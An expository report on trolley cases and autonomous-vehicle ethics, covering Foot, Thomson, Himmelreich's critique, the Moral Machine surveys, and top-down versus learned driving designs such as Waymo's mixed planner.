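# Trolley cases and the choice of design framework for autonomous vehicles

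## What a trolley case is and how it reached self-driving cars

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, at least within set conditions. Suppose an AV is approaching a tunnel when a person suddenly appears in its path, too close for it to stop. It will kill the person if it keeps going, or hit the tunnel wall and kill its passenger if it swerves. Philosophers call this kind of situation a trolley case. *Never Mind the Trolley*, by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2018), opens with this case and argues that trolley cases suit one way of building a car, in which designers state principles and the car applies them. This report examines whether trolley cases presuppose that kind of car and, if they do, what people can still learn from them when choosing between it and a car that learns to drive from examples.

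Driverless cars already carry paying passengers on a large scale. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached 14 US cities at the start of September 2026 (Holt, 2026, *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's figures (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

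### The tram, the switch and the footbridge

The first trolley case appeared in a paper about abortion, Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot wanted to test a doctrine that Catholic moralists had long defended, which holds that a person may sometimes knowingly cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two tracks to take. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. She compared the driver with a judge who faces a mob holding five hostages. The mob demands a culprit for a crime whose perpetrator is unknown, and the judge can prevent bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed.

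In both stories one man dies in place of five, but Foot expected her readers to agree at once that the driver should steer towards the one, and to recoil from what the judge would do. Under the doctrine, the difference is that the judge needs his victim's death and the driver does not. Foot had once found that explanation conclusive, but in the paper she prefers one based on two duties: a negative duty not to injure people, and a weaker positive duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one man to help others, which the weaker duty does not justify.

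In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) challenged this answer with a case in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can switch the trolley onto the side track. If the bystander does nothing, she kills nobody but lets five people die. So if killing one is worse than letting five die, she must not use the switch. Thomson thought that she may. In the footbridge case, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and the only way to stop it is to push a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would not be permissible.

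Thomson argued that the bystander only redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and that throwing a switch does not in itself violate anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. Few consider the question settled. In *The Trolley Problem*, a later collection of essays with the same title as Thomson's article, Hallvard Lillehammer notes that Thomson herself came to deny that the bystander may throw the switch.

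### One case and a comparison of cases

Thomson gave the name "trolley problem" to a comparison. She asked why the bystander may turn the trolley although a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. The puzzle is why the verdicts are opposite, so it requires more than one case. People often use the phrase more loosely, for one tragic choice or, as Lillehammer notes, for a whole style of philosophy that works with schematic examples and fixed outcomes. The tunnel example is a trolley case, but it would become part of a trolley problem only if someone paired it with a seemingly similar case that drew the opposite judgment.

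Himmelreich gives three conditions that any trolley case must meet: a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the agent can still choose how to distribute the harm, and the agent knows with certainty what outcome each action will have. The tunnel example meets all three by stipulation, since the car will hit something, it can choose what to hit, and someone will certainly die.

The most artificial condition is certainty. Foot noted in 1967 that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the side track would die, since he might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on while the tram went by. She set this uncertainty aside because she was testing a doctrine about intention, and ignoring it did little harm for that purpose. A car on a road can only work with probabilities, both about whether it can still avoid a crash and about who will be hurt.

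Himmelreich also suspects that the first two conditions seldom hold together. If the car is moving slowly enough to have time for a meaningful choice, the passenger would probably survive hitting the tunnel wall, so the harms would no longer be equal. A car moving fast enough to kill the passenger may have too little control left to choose anything. He acknowledges that engineering facts could prove this worry wrong. He does not rely on the rarity of such crashes, since rare events will still happen over enough miles.

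Defenders of trolley cases describe them in much the same way. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Geoff Keeling (2019) defines them as cases in which a car must choose between two actions with known consequences. Each action spreads benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and it is impossible to satisfy the interests of all of them. His definition does not mention a collision, but it still requires the consequences to be certain. The two philosophers largely agree on what trolley cases are but disagree about their usefulness.

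### From moral philosophy to the road

Trolley cases entered the discussion of AVs through newspaper opinion pieces, and then through research papers and policy documents. The earliest opinion piece that Himmelreich cites dates from 2012. To these writers, a dilemma that had looked purely hypothetical now seemed about to happen. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, gave the usual reasons for taking it seriously. With millions of AVs in traffic, even improbable events will occur, and even if they never did, a program would still need a rule for them.

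Foot and Thomson needed at least two cases, because their evidence was the contrast between the verdicts. Writers on AVs have more often taken cases one at a time and asked what the car should do in each. Answers to that question look much like instructions to the car, unlike answers to Thomson's question.

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and his co-authors ran six online surveys that put single cases to US residents. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged 23% when it would save only one. Approval stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when respondents imagined a relative in the car with them.

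Respondents were reluctant to buy such a car themselves. On a scale that ran to 100, their median likelihood of buying an AV that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise casualties was 19, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers no matter what. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for use in a car they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like others to ride in self-sacrificing cars but has a reason to ride in one that protects its passengers.

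Respondents also disliked the idea of making the self-sacrificing program compulsory. Their median likelihood of buying an AV fell from 59 without such a regulation to 21 with it. A law meant to save lives could therefore lead to more deaths if it kept people in more dangerous human-driven cars for longer. However, respondents were stating intentions about a product that nobody could yet buy, the sample may not represent the country, and the researchers warn that the attitudes might not last. The surveys also asked about buying a car, whereas Waymo passengers hail one for a single ride, so the results don't show whether people who refuse to own a self-sacrificing car would also refuse to ride in one.

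### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the Moral Machine, a website that turned the same sort of question into a game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The accepted manuscript by Awad and colleagues gives the number of participants as over 2.3 million.

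Each screen showed an AV about to crash and two possible outcomes, and the user clicked on the preferred one. In one example, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of twenty, including a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

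Users faced thirteen dilemmas per session. The program generated one at random and drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, with two for each of six contrasts: human or pet, more lives or fewer, young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. In each dilemma, it also varied whether a group would survive if the car did nothing, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. For each of these nine factors, the team calculated how much more likely users were to spare characters with one attribute than with its opposite, averaging over everything else in the scene. Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. The other strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. The strength of several preferences differed between three large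 clusters of countries.

The exercise reached its scale because anyone could play, so the players were self-selected. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not take the results as the last word on what societies want. They also concede that the game assumed complete certainty about who the characters were and who would die, and they call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic". They note that cars will more often have to distribute risk than certain harm, which the game left out to stay manageable. The game also did not let users choose to treat both groups equally, an option that changes the answers when researchers offer it. The data have still been used for other purposes, including training experimental systems on the players' choices.

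### The framing in recent work

Researchers still work this way. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate AVs, 33 of whom had direct experience developing them. In one scene they presented, an AV rounds a blind bend, finds two pedestrians in the road and must hit one of them. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either crash into it and kill the occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. They then altered the details, such as adding children or moving a pedestrian to the wrong side of the road, to see what would change the interviewees' minds.

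Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake, ten cited the rules of the road, and ten cited who was responsible for the danger. However the interviewers changed the second scene, eight would not let the car swerve into the pedestrian because the occupant, unlike the pedestrian, had accepted the risk of travelling. The sample was almost entirely Western, and the counts cannot be used to rank the considerations because the follow-up questions differed between interviews.

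The experts who refused to accept the dilemma are more relevant to the question of design. Milford and colleagues describe six participants as evasive or avoidant. One of them said that the car "does not only have these two options" and should decide by distributing risk according to several principles. Another objected that steering and braking are continuous. Both avoided the question on the grounds that the scenario misdescribes what a car can do. The first expert did have a moral view, and argued elsewhere in the interview that responsibility should count as one principle among others.

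The idea that designers should build moral instructions into the car also appears outside discussions of trolley scenarios. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in realistic traffic simulations, cites several scholars who want AVs to have "ethical settings" that guide the cars' behaviour by values such as safety, fairness and passenger comfort.

### Four uses and a wider question

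Himmelreich grants trolley cases four uses before he criticises them. Philosophers can compare them to draw out moral distinctions, as Foot and Thomson did. Experimenters can put them to large numbers of people and vary one feature at a time, as the Moral Machine does. Teachers can use them to get a class arguing. They also bring out the social dilemma that Bonnefon and his co-authors measured, which any government regulating AVs would have to take into account. Himmelreich acknowledges the rejoinder that nobody meant the cases to do what he says they fail to do. He objects specifically to their role in AV ethics, where he thinks writers treat a trolley case as a model of the ethical challenge that a self-driving car poses.

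Keeling calls that challenge the moral design problem, the question of what values an AV's decision-making should reflect. The problem arises when somebody is bound to be hurt, and equally when a car nears a crossing and must brake harder or more gently for a pedestrian who may or may not step out. The name does not prejudge the dispute, since a person can take the problem seriously and still doubt that trolley cases help to solve it.

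Solving it would also leave much of the engineering undecided. Two manufacturers might agree on exactly how much delay to accept for a given gain in a pedestrian's safety. One could write that trade-off into a formula that scores each possible path, while the other could train a system on examples of driving that balances the two well. They would share the same values but use different design frameworks, which are general ways of producing a car's behaviour.

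## Design frameworks: written rules, learned driving and mixtures of the two

Many times a second, an AV senses its surroundings, classifies what it has sensed, predicts how things will move, plans a path and speed, and steers and brakes accordingly. Suppose a pedestrian is standing between two parked vans. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, registers a shape about the height of an adult. Cameras supply the detail that lets software classify the shape as a person, and radar tracks the person's speed, even through rain or fog. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes these roles for the sensors, along with a detailed map that the car treats as one more input. Prediction software estimates how likely the person is to step out. The planner, which chooses the path and speed, then determines whether to slow down.

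The manufacturer with the formula uses top-down design, in which designers state principles, rules or costs and the car applies them. For example, the designers specify how to weigh delay against a pedestrian's safety, and the planner calculates the result. The manufacturer with the trained system uses bottom-up design, in which the car learns its behaviour from examples or rewards, usually with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. When this car slows for a pedestrian, the values set in training cause it to, and no line of code contains the reason. Himmelreich likens top-down design to conscious deliberation and bottom-up design to intuition.

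A mixed design combines written rules with learned driving. For example, a learned planner may propose a path that a check based on written rules can reject. A car's framework is hard to infer from its sensors and classifiers, because a planner that applies written rules can still use a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

### A planner that adds up costs

A cost function is a formula that scores each possible path by weighted factors such as collision risk, delay and comfort. The planner takes the path with the lowest total. In an invented example, much simpler than real driving, the car can pass the vans at its present speed with a 0.02 chance of hitting the pedestrian and no delay. If it slows, the chance falls to 0.002 and the passenger loses 3 seconds. Each second of delay counts as 1, and the designers must choose how much a collision counts.

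| Weight on a collision | Score for keeping speed | Score for slowing | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 × 1,000 + 0 = 20 | 0.002 × 1,000 + 3 = 5 | Slows |
| 100 | 0.02 × 100 + 0 = 2 | 0.002 × 100 + 3 = 3.2 | Keeps its speed |

Slowing reduces the risk of a collision by 0.018 and adds 3 seconds, so the car slows only if the weight is above 3 ÷ 0.018, or about 167. A designer who picks 150 has decided that the car will not slow here or in any other case with the same numbers. Even at the higher weight in the table, a collision counts as no worse than 1,000 seconds of delay, about 17 minutes, which hardly anyone would defend publicly. But a very large weight would make the car too cautious. At a million, it would accept a 3-second delay to remove any risk greater than three in a million, and it would probably crawl past every parked van.

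The car's choice depends on predicted probabilities as well as weights. Suppose the prediction software puts the chance of a collision at 0.003 instead of 0.02, and slowing would again cut it to a tenth. With all the weights unchanged, keeping speed now scores 3 and slowing scores 3.3, so the car does not slow. If a neural network produced the estimate, then a learned component has changed the outcome of a decision that looks entirely top-down.

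A large enough penalty on one path can always outweigh a penalty on another. Designers who want a limit that nothing can outweigh can write a rule that rejects certain paths whatever their score. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, expected engineers to treat ethics as additional constraints for a program to satisfy. Some constraints would be specific, such as obeying the posted speed limit, and others abstract, such as never harming a human being. Hard constraints would hold without exception, while the program could stretch soft ones to meet other goals. They compared this with philosophers' distinction between absolute duties and duties that a weightier consideration can override.

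Much technical work on driving has followed that pattern. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), this work largely expresses traffic rules, safety principles and ethical requirements as constraints, cost functions or decision rules. One of the paper's examples is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. It turns responsibilities for safety into rules for responding properly to a situation.

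### Learning from examples and rewards

Imitation learning trains a network on recordings of people driving. For each recorded moment, the network receives the sensor data and outputs a path. The training program compares that path with the one the human driver took and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After enough repetitions, the network slows for a half-hidden pedestrian because the drivers in the recordings did, although nobody has specified how many seconds of delay the pedestrian's safety is worth.

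A well-known weakness of copying human drivers is that small errors build on each other. A network that drifts a little towards the kerb soon faces a situation that few careful drivers ever had, so the recordings contain little about how to recover. Replaying recorded traffic is a poor test for this because the other cars don't respond to the AV. Waymo therefore relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts. If the AV brakes hard, the simulated car behind it has to brake as well.

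Reinforcement learning does not need a driver to copy. The network drives in simulation, receives rewards and penalties for what happens, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. The penalties can be the same numbers as in a cost function. If a developer sets a penalty of 1,000 for a collision, a path with a 0.02 chance of one will lose 20 points on average over many runs, just as in the table. A cost-function planner calculates this on the road each time, whereas a trained network relies on the behaviour it learned in simulation. That behaviour may not match the intended trade-off, especially in situations that the simulator seldom generated. Choosing the recordings and the rewards is therefore also a moral decision, made long before the car is on the road.

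In a pure "end-to-end" system, a single trained network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, with no separate planner to inspect. Engineers also use the phrase for a way of training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes errors in the final output back through every component during training, so that all of them improve together. The model still produces an explicit list of objects and road features that other software can check, so it does not run as a single sealed network. A company's statement that it uses end-to-end learning therefore does not establish how the finished car's software is structured.

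### Where the standards come from and how the behaviour comes about

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" have a history in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) traces the division to *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which classified approaches by whether a machine's moral standards come from a theory, from learning or from both.

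Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" in an ethical sense. A top-down machine is controlled by an ethical theory such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A bottom-up machine explores different courses of action and earns rewards for the praiseworthy ones, so it has to discover the standard itself.

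In the engineering sense, "top-down" and "bottom-up" describe how behaviour comes about. Wallach points out that engineers typically work in both directions on the same machine, analysing the task from the top and assembling components from the bottom, and that the engineer, rather than the machine, may do the learning. For a car on the road, the question is whether the running system applies a stated rule or cost function, or produces behaviour it has learned. Himmelreich's definitions mostly follow this sense, because he contrasts principles that steer a process directly with behaviour that a neural network acquires.

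A system can be top-down in one sense and bottom-up in the other. A developer might show thousands of people short films of cars passing pedestrians, work out from their answers how much delay they would accept for a given gain in safety, and write that figure into a cost function. The car would be bottom-up in the ethical sense, because its standard comes from examples of human judgment, but top-down in the engineering sense, because it applies an explicit formula. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes hybrids of this kind as an emerging field. They learn some of what an ethical theory needs, such as the value of each outcome, and then apply the theory top-down. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) takes a similar approach in medicine, combining learning from people's moral judgments with a minimal theory that consists of a set of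 morally relevant features.

The reverse combination also exists. Bi and colleagues used a language model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then reduced the 40 candidates by hand to ten driving principles, including benevolence, moderation and propriety. These principles guide a language model that drives a simulated car. The system is top-down in the ethical sense because its standards come from a written tradition. In the engineering sense it is largely bottom-up, because a trained model produces each action without a formula for converting a principle such as moderation into a following distance.

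In their survey of 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer and colleagues rightly classified ethical theory and technology separately, and they criticised an earlier scheme for mixing them in one category. The ethical sense of "top-down" and "bottom-up" is also ambiguous. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) note that "values" can mean either what people actually prefer or principles that someone could reasonably defend, and they link this distinction to the division between bottom-up and top-down. A car that imitates ordinary drivers learns to do what they do, whether or not they ought to do it.

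### Explaining, revising and testing a car

After a near miss beside the parked vans, an investigator could open the records of a cost-function planner and find that keeping speed scored 2 and slowing scored 3.2, a reason that people can dispute. The kidney-exchange paper cites the same advantage of top-down organisation, which lets a machine justify its decisions by principles humans can follow. A learned planner leaves no such record, and Himmelreich describes the reasons behind its choices as often inscrutable. However, a cost function does not explain its own inputs, and the reason the planner used a probability of 0.02 may lie inside a neural network.

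Another advantage of top-down design, according to Himmelreich, is that people can, to some extent, change a decision later. Raising the collision weight from 100 to 1,000 takes a moment. The effect on the pedestrian by the vans is easy to calculate, but the effect on the rest of the city is harder to work out because the same weight applies on every street.

To revise a learned planner, developers change what it learns from and then check how the rest of its behaviour has changed. At Waymo, a separate AI system called the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving. The company generates better alternatives as training data, tests the result in simulation and releases the new version only after a safety review. This process is slower than editing a number in a written rule, but it can correct behaviour that nobody knows how to write a rule for.

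Written rules have a clearer advantage in testing. *Specifying Agent Ethics* explains that top-down systems are generally easier to verify, because programmers have long experience of proving things about programs that reason with symbols. For systems that learn, verification gives probabilities that depend on strong assumptions. An engineer might prove that a planner never chooses a path within a metre of a detected pedestrian, but the proof would not cover a pedestrian whom the classifier had mistaken for a signpost. To test the whole car, developers using either approach must therefore rely on driving and simulation. Waymo says it has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation.

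Both approaches have difficulty with unfamiliar situations, in different ways. Allen, Wallach and Smit said the constraint approach produces a "bounded morality", in which a system behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits what its designers foresaw. In other situations, rules may conflict or not apply. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) lists conflict between rules and poor adaptability among the weaknesses of top-down methods.

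Himmelreich's difficulty arises well inside the boundary. People understand the instruction "slow down", but how much a car should slow depends on whether another car is close behind and how many pedestrians the neighbourhood usually has at that hour. He doubts that designers can specify all this. Learning handles these differences better, provided that the data contain enough examples of them. But it offers no assurance about a scene unlike anything in training, and Bi and colleagues list generalisation to rare events among the unsolved problems of both imitation and reinforcement learning.

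Developers can avoid some surprises by limiting the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the car drives itself. In *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues use these conditions to explain the industry's scale of automation. A level 4 car needs no human help in suitable settings, and a level 5 car would need none anywhere. They would expect a level 5 car, among other things, to tell whether it is waiting in a traffic queue or stuck behind a procession. A rule about obstacles would not distinguish the two, because both consist of slow-moving obstacles.

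### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Waymo began with many specialised modules, such as separate ones to detect pedestrians, track cars and detect when a light turned green. It found them impossible to maintain at scale and has merged them into a few large models, in which the data, more than the engineers' prior assumptions, determine what is relevant. In the current design, which Waymo described in December 2025, a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. The full-sized models are too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

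Waymo's car has what this report calls a mixed design. A learned planner proposes paths, and a validation layer then applies the designers' explicit limits. This layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls this choice "non-negotiable" for safe driverless operation at scale.

It is less clear how much of the backstop consists of written rules. Waymo calls the layer itself "AI-based" and mentions techniques like reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Some learning is probably unavoidable, because even if designers write down a minimum gap between the car and a pedestrian, software still has to predict where the pedestrian will be in two seconds.

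Waymo also describes the layer as independent, but in its 2025 account the world decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies heavily on those signals, it could also miss a pedestrian whom the main model overlooks. Waymo does not specify how much information the two share.

Some of Waymo's rivals rely more on learning. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Tesla's version uses cameras alone. By that description, all three use bottom-up design. However, the description is a journalist's one-sentence summary in an article about a competitor's criticism of them, and it does not establish whether their cars also contain written checks or intermediate steps. Responsibility-Sensitive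 Safety also does not establish how Mobileye builds its planners today, because a published set of rules can serve as the planner itself or as a check on a learned one.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made this criticism. He told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car in traffic cannot try again after an error. Waymo is in a good position to know, but it also has an interest in the answer. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour the company with the longest record.

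Thirumalai gave no figures for the comparison. Waymo's more than 200 million driverless miles are strong evidence that a mixed design can work, but they reflect the whole system, including its sensors and maps, so they do not show how much the validation layer contributes. They also do not rule out that a single network will do as well later.

Despite their differences, the companies have moved in the same direction. Neither Waymo's learned planner nor the end-to-end systems that Axios describes choose a path mainly by using a cost function like the one in the table. The explicit principles that remain in Waymo's car mostly exclude paths rather than rank them. Such a check can stop the car from taking an illegal path past the vans, but the learned planner has already determined how cautiously the car will pass them within the law.

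### Driving models that reason in words

Language models complicate this picture because they can produce something that looks like deliberation. Waymo gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision, where the car has to work out what the gestures mean. The 2025 account uses the example of a burning vehicle. The lanes around it may be clear, so a planner that checks only for free space could drive on, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo calls these signals "hints". They inform the world decoder, which still generates the path.

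The model may also output its reasons as text. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026), a presentation by the head of the company's machine-learning platform, includes a diagram of the model that lists "rationales" and text as well as driving actions. The diagram does not show whether a rationale helps to produce the action or merely accompanies it.

The Confucian system of Bi and colleagues relies much more on language. Software describes the surrounding traffic in writing, and a language model responds with a chain of reasoning and one of five actions: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, decelerate or carry on. To guide the model, the system supplies the three most relevant of 135 stored cases. Each case records a traffic scene, the principles that apply, the reasoning and the resulting action. A language model drafted the cases, and human reviewers corrected or discarded the poor ones.

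This brings back one benefit of top-down design, since a developer can read the cases and rewrite them without retraining the model. However, the system selects cases by the positions of the surrounding vehicles, whether or not the same principle applies. It compares their current positions with those in each stored scene, does the same for their positions a second later, and ranks the cases by a weighted average of the two comparisons. This may do little harm on a simulated motorway, but the same arrangement of vehicles near a school could call for quite different driving.

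Bi and colleagues tested the system at three levels of traffic complexity, with 200 runs at each. A run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions, one per simulated second, without a collision. The success rates were 93%, 86% and 72%, from the simplest traffic to the most complex, which were 8, 22.5 and 25 percentage points higher than those of the best competing language-model driver. The car still crashed in more than a quarter of the half-minute drives in the most complex traffic, so the results fall far short of justifying its use on a road.

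It is also unclear from the scores whether the principles improved the driving. The competing systems differed in other respects, and a model could drive better because it had seen three good examples of lane changes, even if the remarks about benevolence made no difference. A language model can write a sensible justification for an action it would have chosen anyway. The human reviewers checked that reasoning, scene and principles fitted together in the stored cases, but they did not check the reasons the model composed while driving.

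Experimenters could test whether the model's stated reasoning affects what the car does. They might hold the traffic constant, rewrite the reasoning partway through so that it favours slowing over changing lane, and see whether the car slows. They could also change a detail that the reasoning never mentions, such as the make of the car ahead. If the action changes while the stated reasons stay the same, something other than those reasons is influencing it.

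Tolmeijer and colleagues report the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An aircraft autopilot is implicitly ethical because its designers built it to deliver passengers safely but put no ethics into its software. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge to make decisions. A driving model that reasons in words is an explicit ethical agent if the principles in its text guide its actions, and in that case a learned system includes top-down design in the ethical sense. If the principles don't guide its actions, an investigator who relies on the text after a crash will get the wrong explanation.

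Even if such reasoning accurately reflected how the system decides, its speed would limit its use. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that it increases latency, the time the system takes to respond. Waymo has found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and, on their own, too weak in spatial awareness, so it leaves immediate reactions to the fast part of its system. A car of this kind might have time to reason about how to get around a burning vehicle it detects from a distance. But if a pedestrian steps out from between the vans a second before impact, the fast part responds, without reasoning in words.

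## The argument that trolley cases assume one design framework

The agent in a trolley case sees two outcomes and picks one. A car that has one second to react to a pedestrian does not much resemble that agent. Himmelreich (2018) starts from this agent and objects that if trolley cases suit cars that decide by explicit principles, people who think mainly about such cases will tend to overlook whether to build cars that way.

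### The steps of the argument

Himmelreich does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A trolley case shows an agent making an explicit decision, perhaps by drawing on a general principle.
2. Top-down design builds a step like that into the car, and bottom-up design does not.
3. Nobody can compare design frameworks by asking a question that belongs to only one of them. Trolley cases therefore do not show how the frameworks differ ethically.
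4. Engineers rely heavily on learning, so ethicists who concentrate on trolley cases may drift away from engineering practice.

Himmelreich never states the general principle about comparing frameworks, but he needs something like it to move from a claim about the agent in the case to a claim about what the case leaves out. As an example of an omitted question, he asks whether passengers should have a say in a car's decision if designers can change it at any time. Someone may be sure that the car in the tunnel should hit the wall without knowing whether the passenger should be able to change that setting.

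The example is slightly odd because it concerns a question that arises within top-down design. It shows that trolley cases leave out ethical questions even about the framework they are supposed to suit, which suggests that the omission has a different cause from the one he names.

### Requiring, suggesting and fitting

The claim that trolley cases "assume" top-down design could mean that they require it, so that no trolley case could involve a car without an explicit decision step. It could mean that trolley cases suggest top-down design, because people who think about them tend to picture a car with such a step. Or it could mean only that trolley cases fit top-down design best, because designers can use verdicts about them more easily in a top-down car than in a learned one.

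Himmelreich writes at one point that trolley cases "assume" a top-down approach. But he opens the same discussion by saying that they "lend themselves naturally" to it, and in his summary he writes that they "cohere best" with it. His three conditions for a trolley case also count against taking "assume" strictly, since none of them requires a principle or explicit reasoning. A car whose neural network steers it into the tunnel wall could meet all three. He most plausibly holds that trolley cases fit top-down design best and therefore suggest it.

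Trolley cases do not require top-down design. Himmelreich compares bottom-up design to intuition, and in the same paper he describes surveys like the Moral Machine as collecting people's intuitive judgments. If a person can respond to a trolley case without consulting a principle, a machine designed bottom-up can too.

The claim about fit is much easier to defend. A designer who decides that a car should spare the larger group can write that into a cost function in a line or two, but a single verdict gives a car that learns from examples only one of the many it needs for training.

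The way people write about crashes also provides some evidence for the claim about suggestion. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) imagine a heavy truck veering into the path of a car with five passengers, who will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement and kills an elderly pedestrian. They ask what the car's "pre-set priorities" should be, and argue that leaving it without a determinate response would mean giving up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic. Their wording suggests written rules, although both philosophers criticize the comparison with trolley cases. This evidence is weak because people also speak loosely of "programming" a car that they train.

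Himmelreich calls his overall conclusion "comparative and cautious." He says that trolley cases have an important place, but that writers risk overstating their importance relative to ordinary traffic situations. He concludes that people should rely on the model cautiously and for a limited range of uses, not that it "must be abandoned."

One sentence makes a stronger claim, that trolley cases have an "inability to illuminate questions of design". But if the cases merely fit one framework best, they may still be of some use in another, so this claim needs a different argument.

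### Who does the choosing

In Himmelreich's argument, the car is the agent in the trolley case. Nyholm and Smids argue instead that people make the most morally important decision at the planning stage, when they determine how cars will respond to accidents, and that what we call the car's decisions merely carry out what those people decided.

On this view, both frameworks include an explicit choice. One designer sets a weight for collisions, while another chooses the recordings and rewards used to train a neural network. Both can discuss the choice, consult a principle and record their reasons. The presence of an explicit chooser in a trolley case therefore doesn't indicate which framework the car uses.

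Himmelreich quotes this passage to show how much design decisions matter, and adds in a note that Nyholm and Smids were not discussing different approaches to artificial intelligence. He could also use the rest of their argument, because they present the planning stage as a reason to distrust the comparison with trolley cases. The person at the switch has to act at once and alone, on a few stipulated facts, whereas citizens, lawyers, engineers, manufacturers and others plan a car's responses together in advance and can consider anything they think relevant. Nyholm and Smids mention that even the right moral principle may differ between the two situations. Minimising the expected number of deaths can seem more reasonable as a plan for a whole fleet than as a standard for judging what one driver did in an emergency.

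This gives Himmelreich a good reply. The case seems to require a car that decides if the chooser is the car, but if the chooser is the designer, no collision is imminent and the outcomes are uncertain, so it is no longer a trolley case by his definition. Even so, a planning group can still use a trolley case such as the tunnel as one of many examples when it discusses what any acceptable car should do, whether it then writes a rule or collects training data.

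### Judging a learned car from outside

People can also judge what a car does without supposing that it reasons. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that dispenses coffee, without being asked, to people its program selects. Observers eventually notice that it serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but people can still object that it discriminates.

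The same is true of a car that has learned to drive. If it regularly protected its passenger by putting cyclists at greater risk, people could criticise the pattern without finding a principle in the network. They could also test the car in simulated trolley cases and judge the results as they would for a car that follows rules.

Evans and colleagues also challenge the contrast between the frameworks by denying that any machine deliberates about ethics. They argue that even a machine that applies a moral theory as a formula is not deliberating, because it doesn't understand what its symbols mean. A planner that adds up costs is calculating, as a neural network is. If they are right, the explicit step in a top-down car is less like the decision in a trolley case than it appears.

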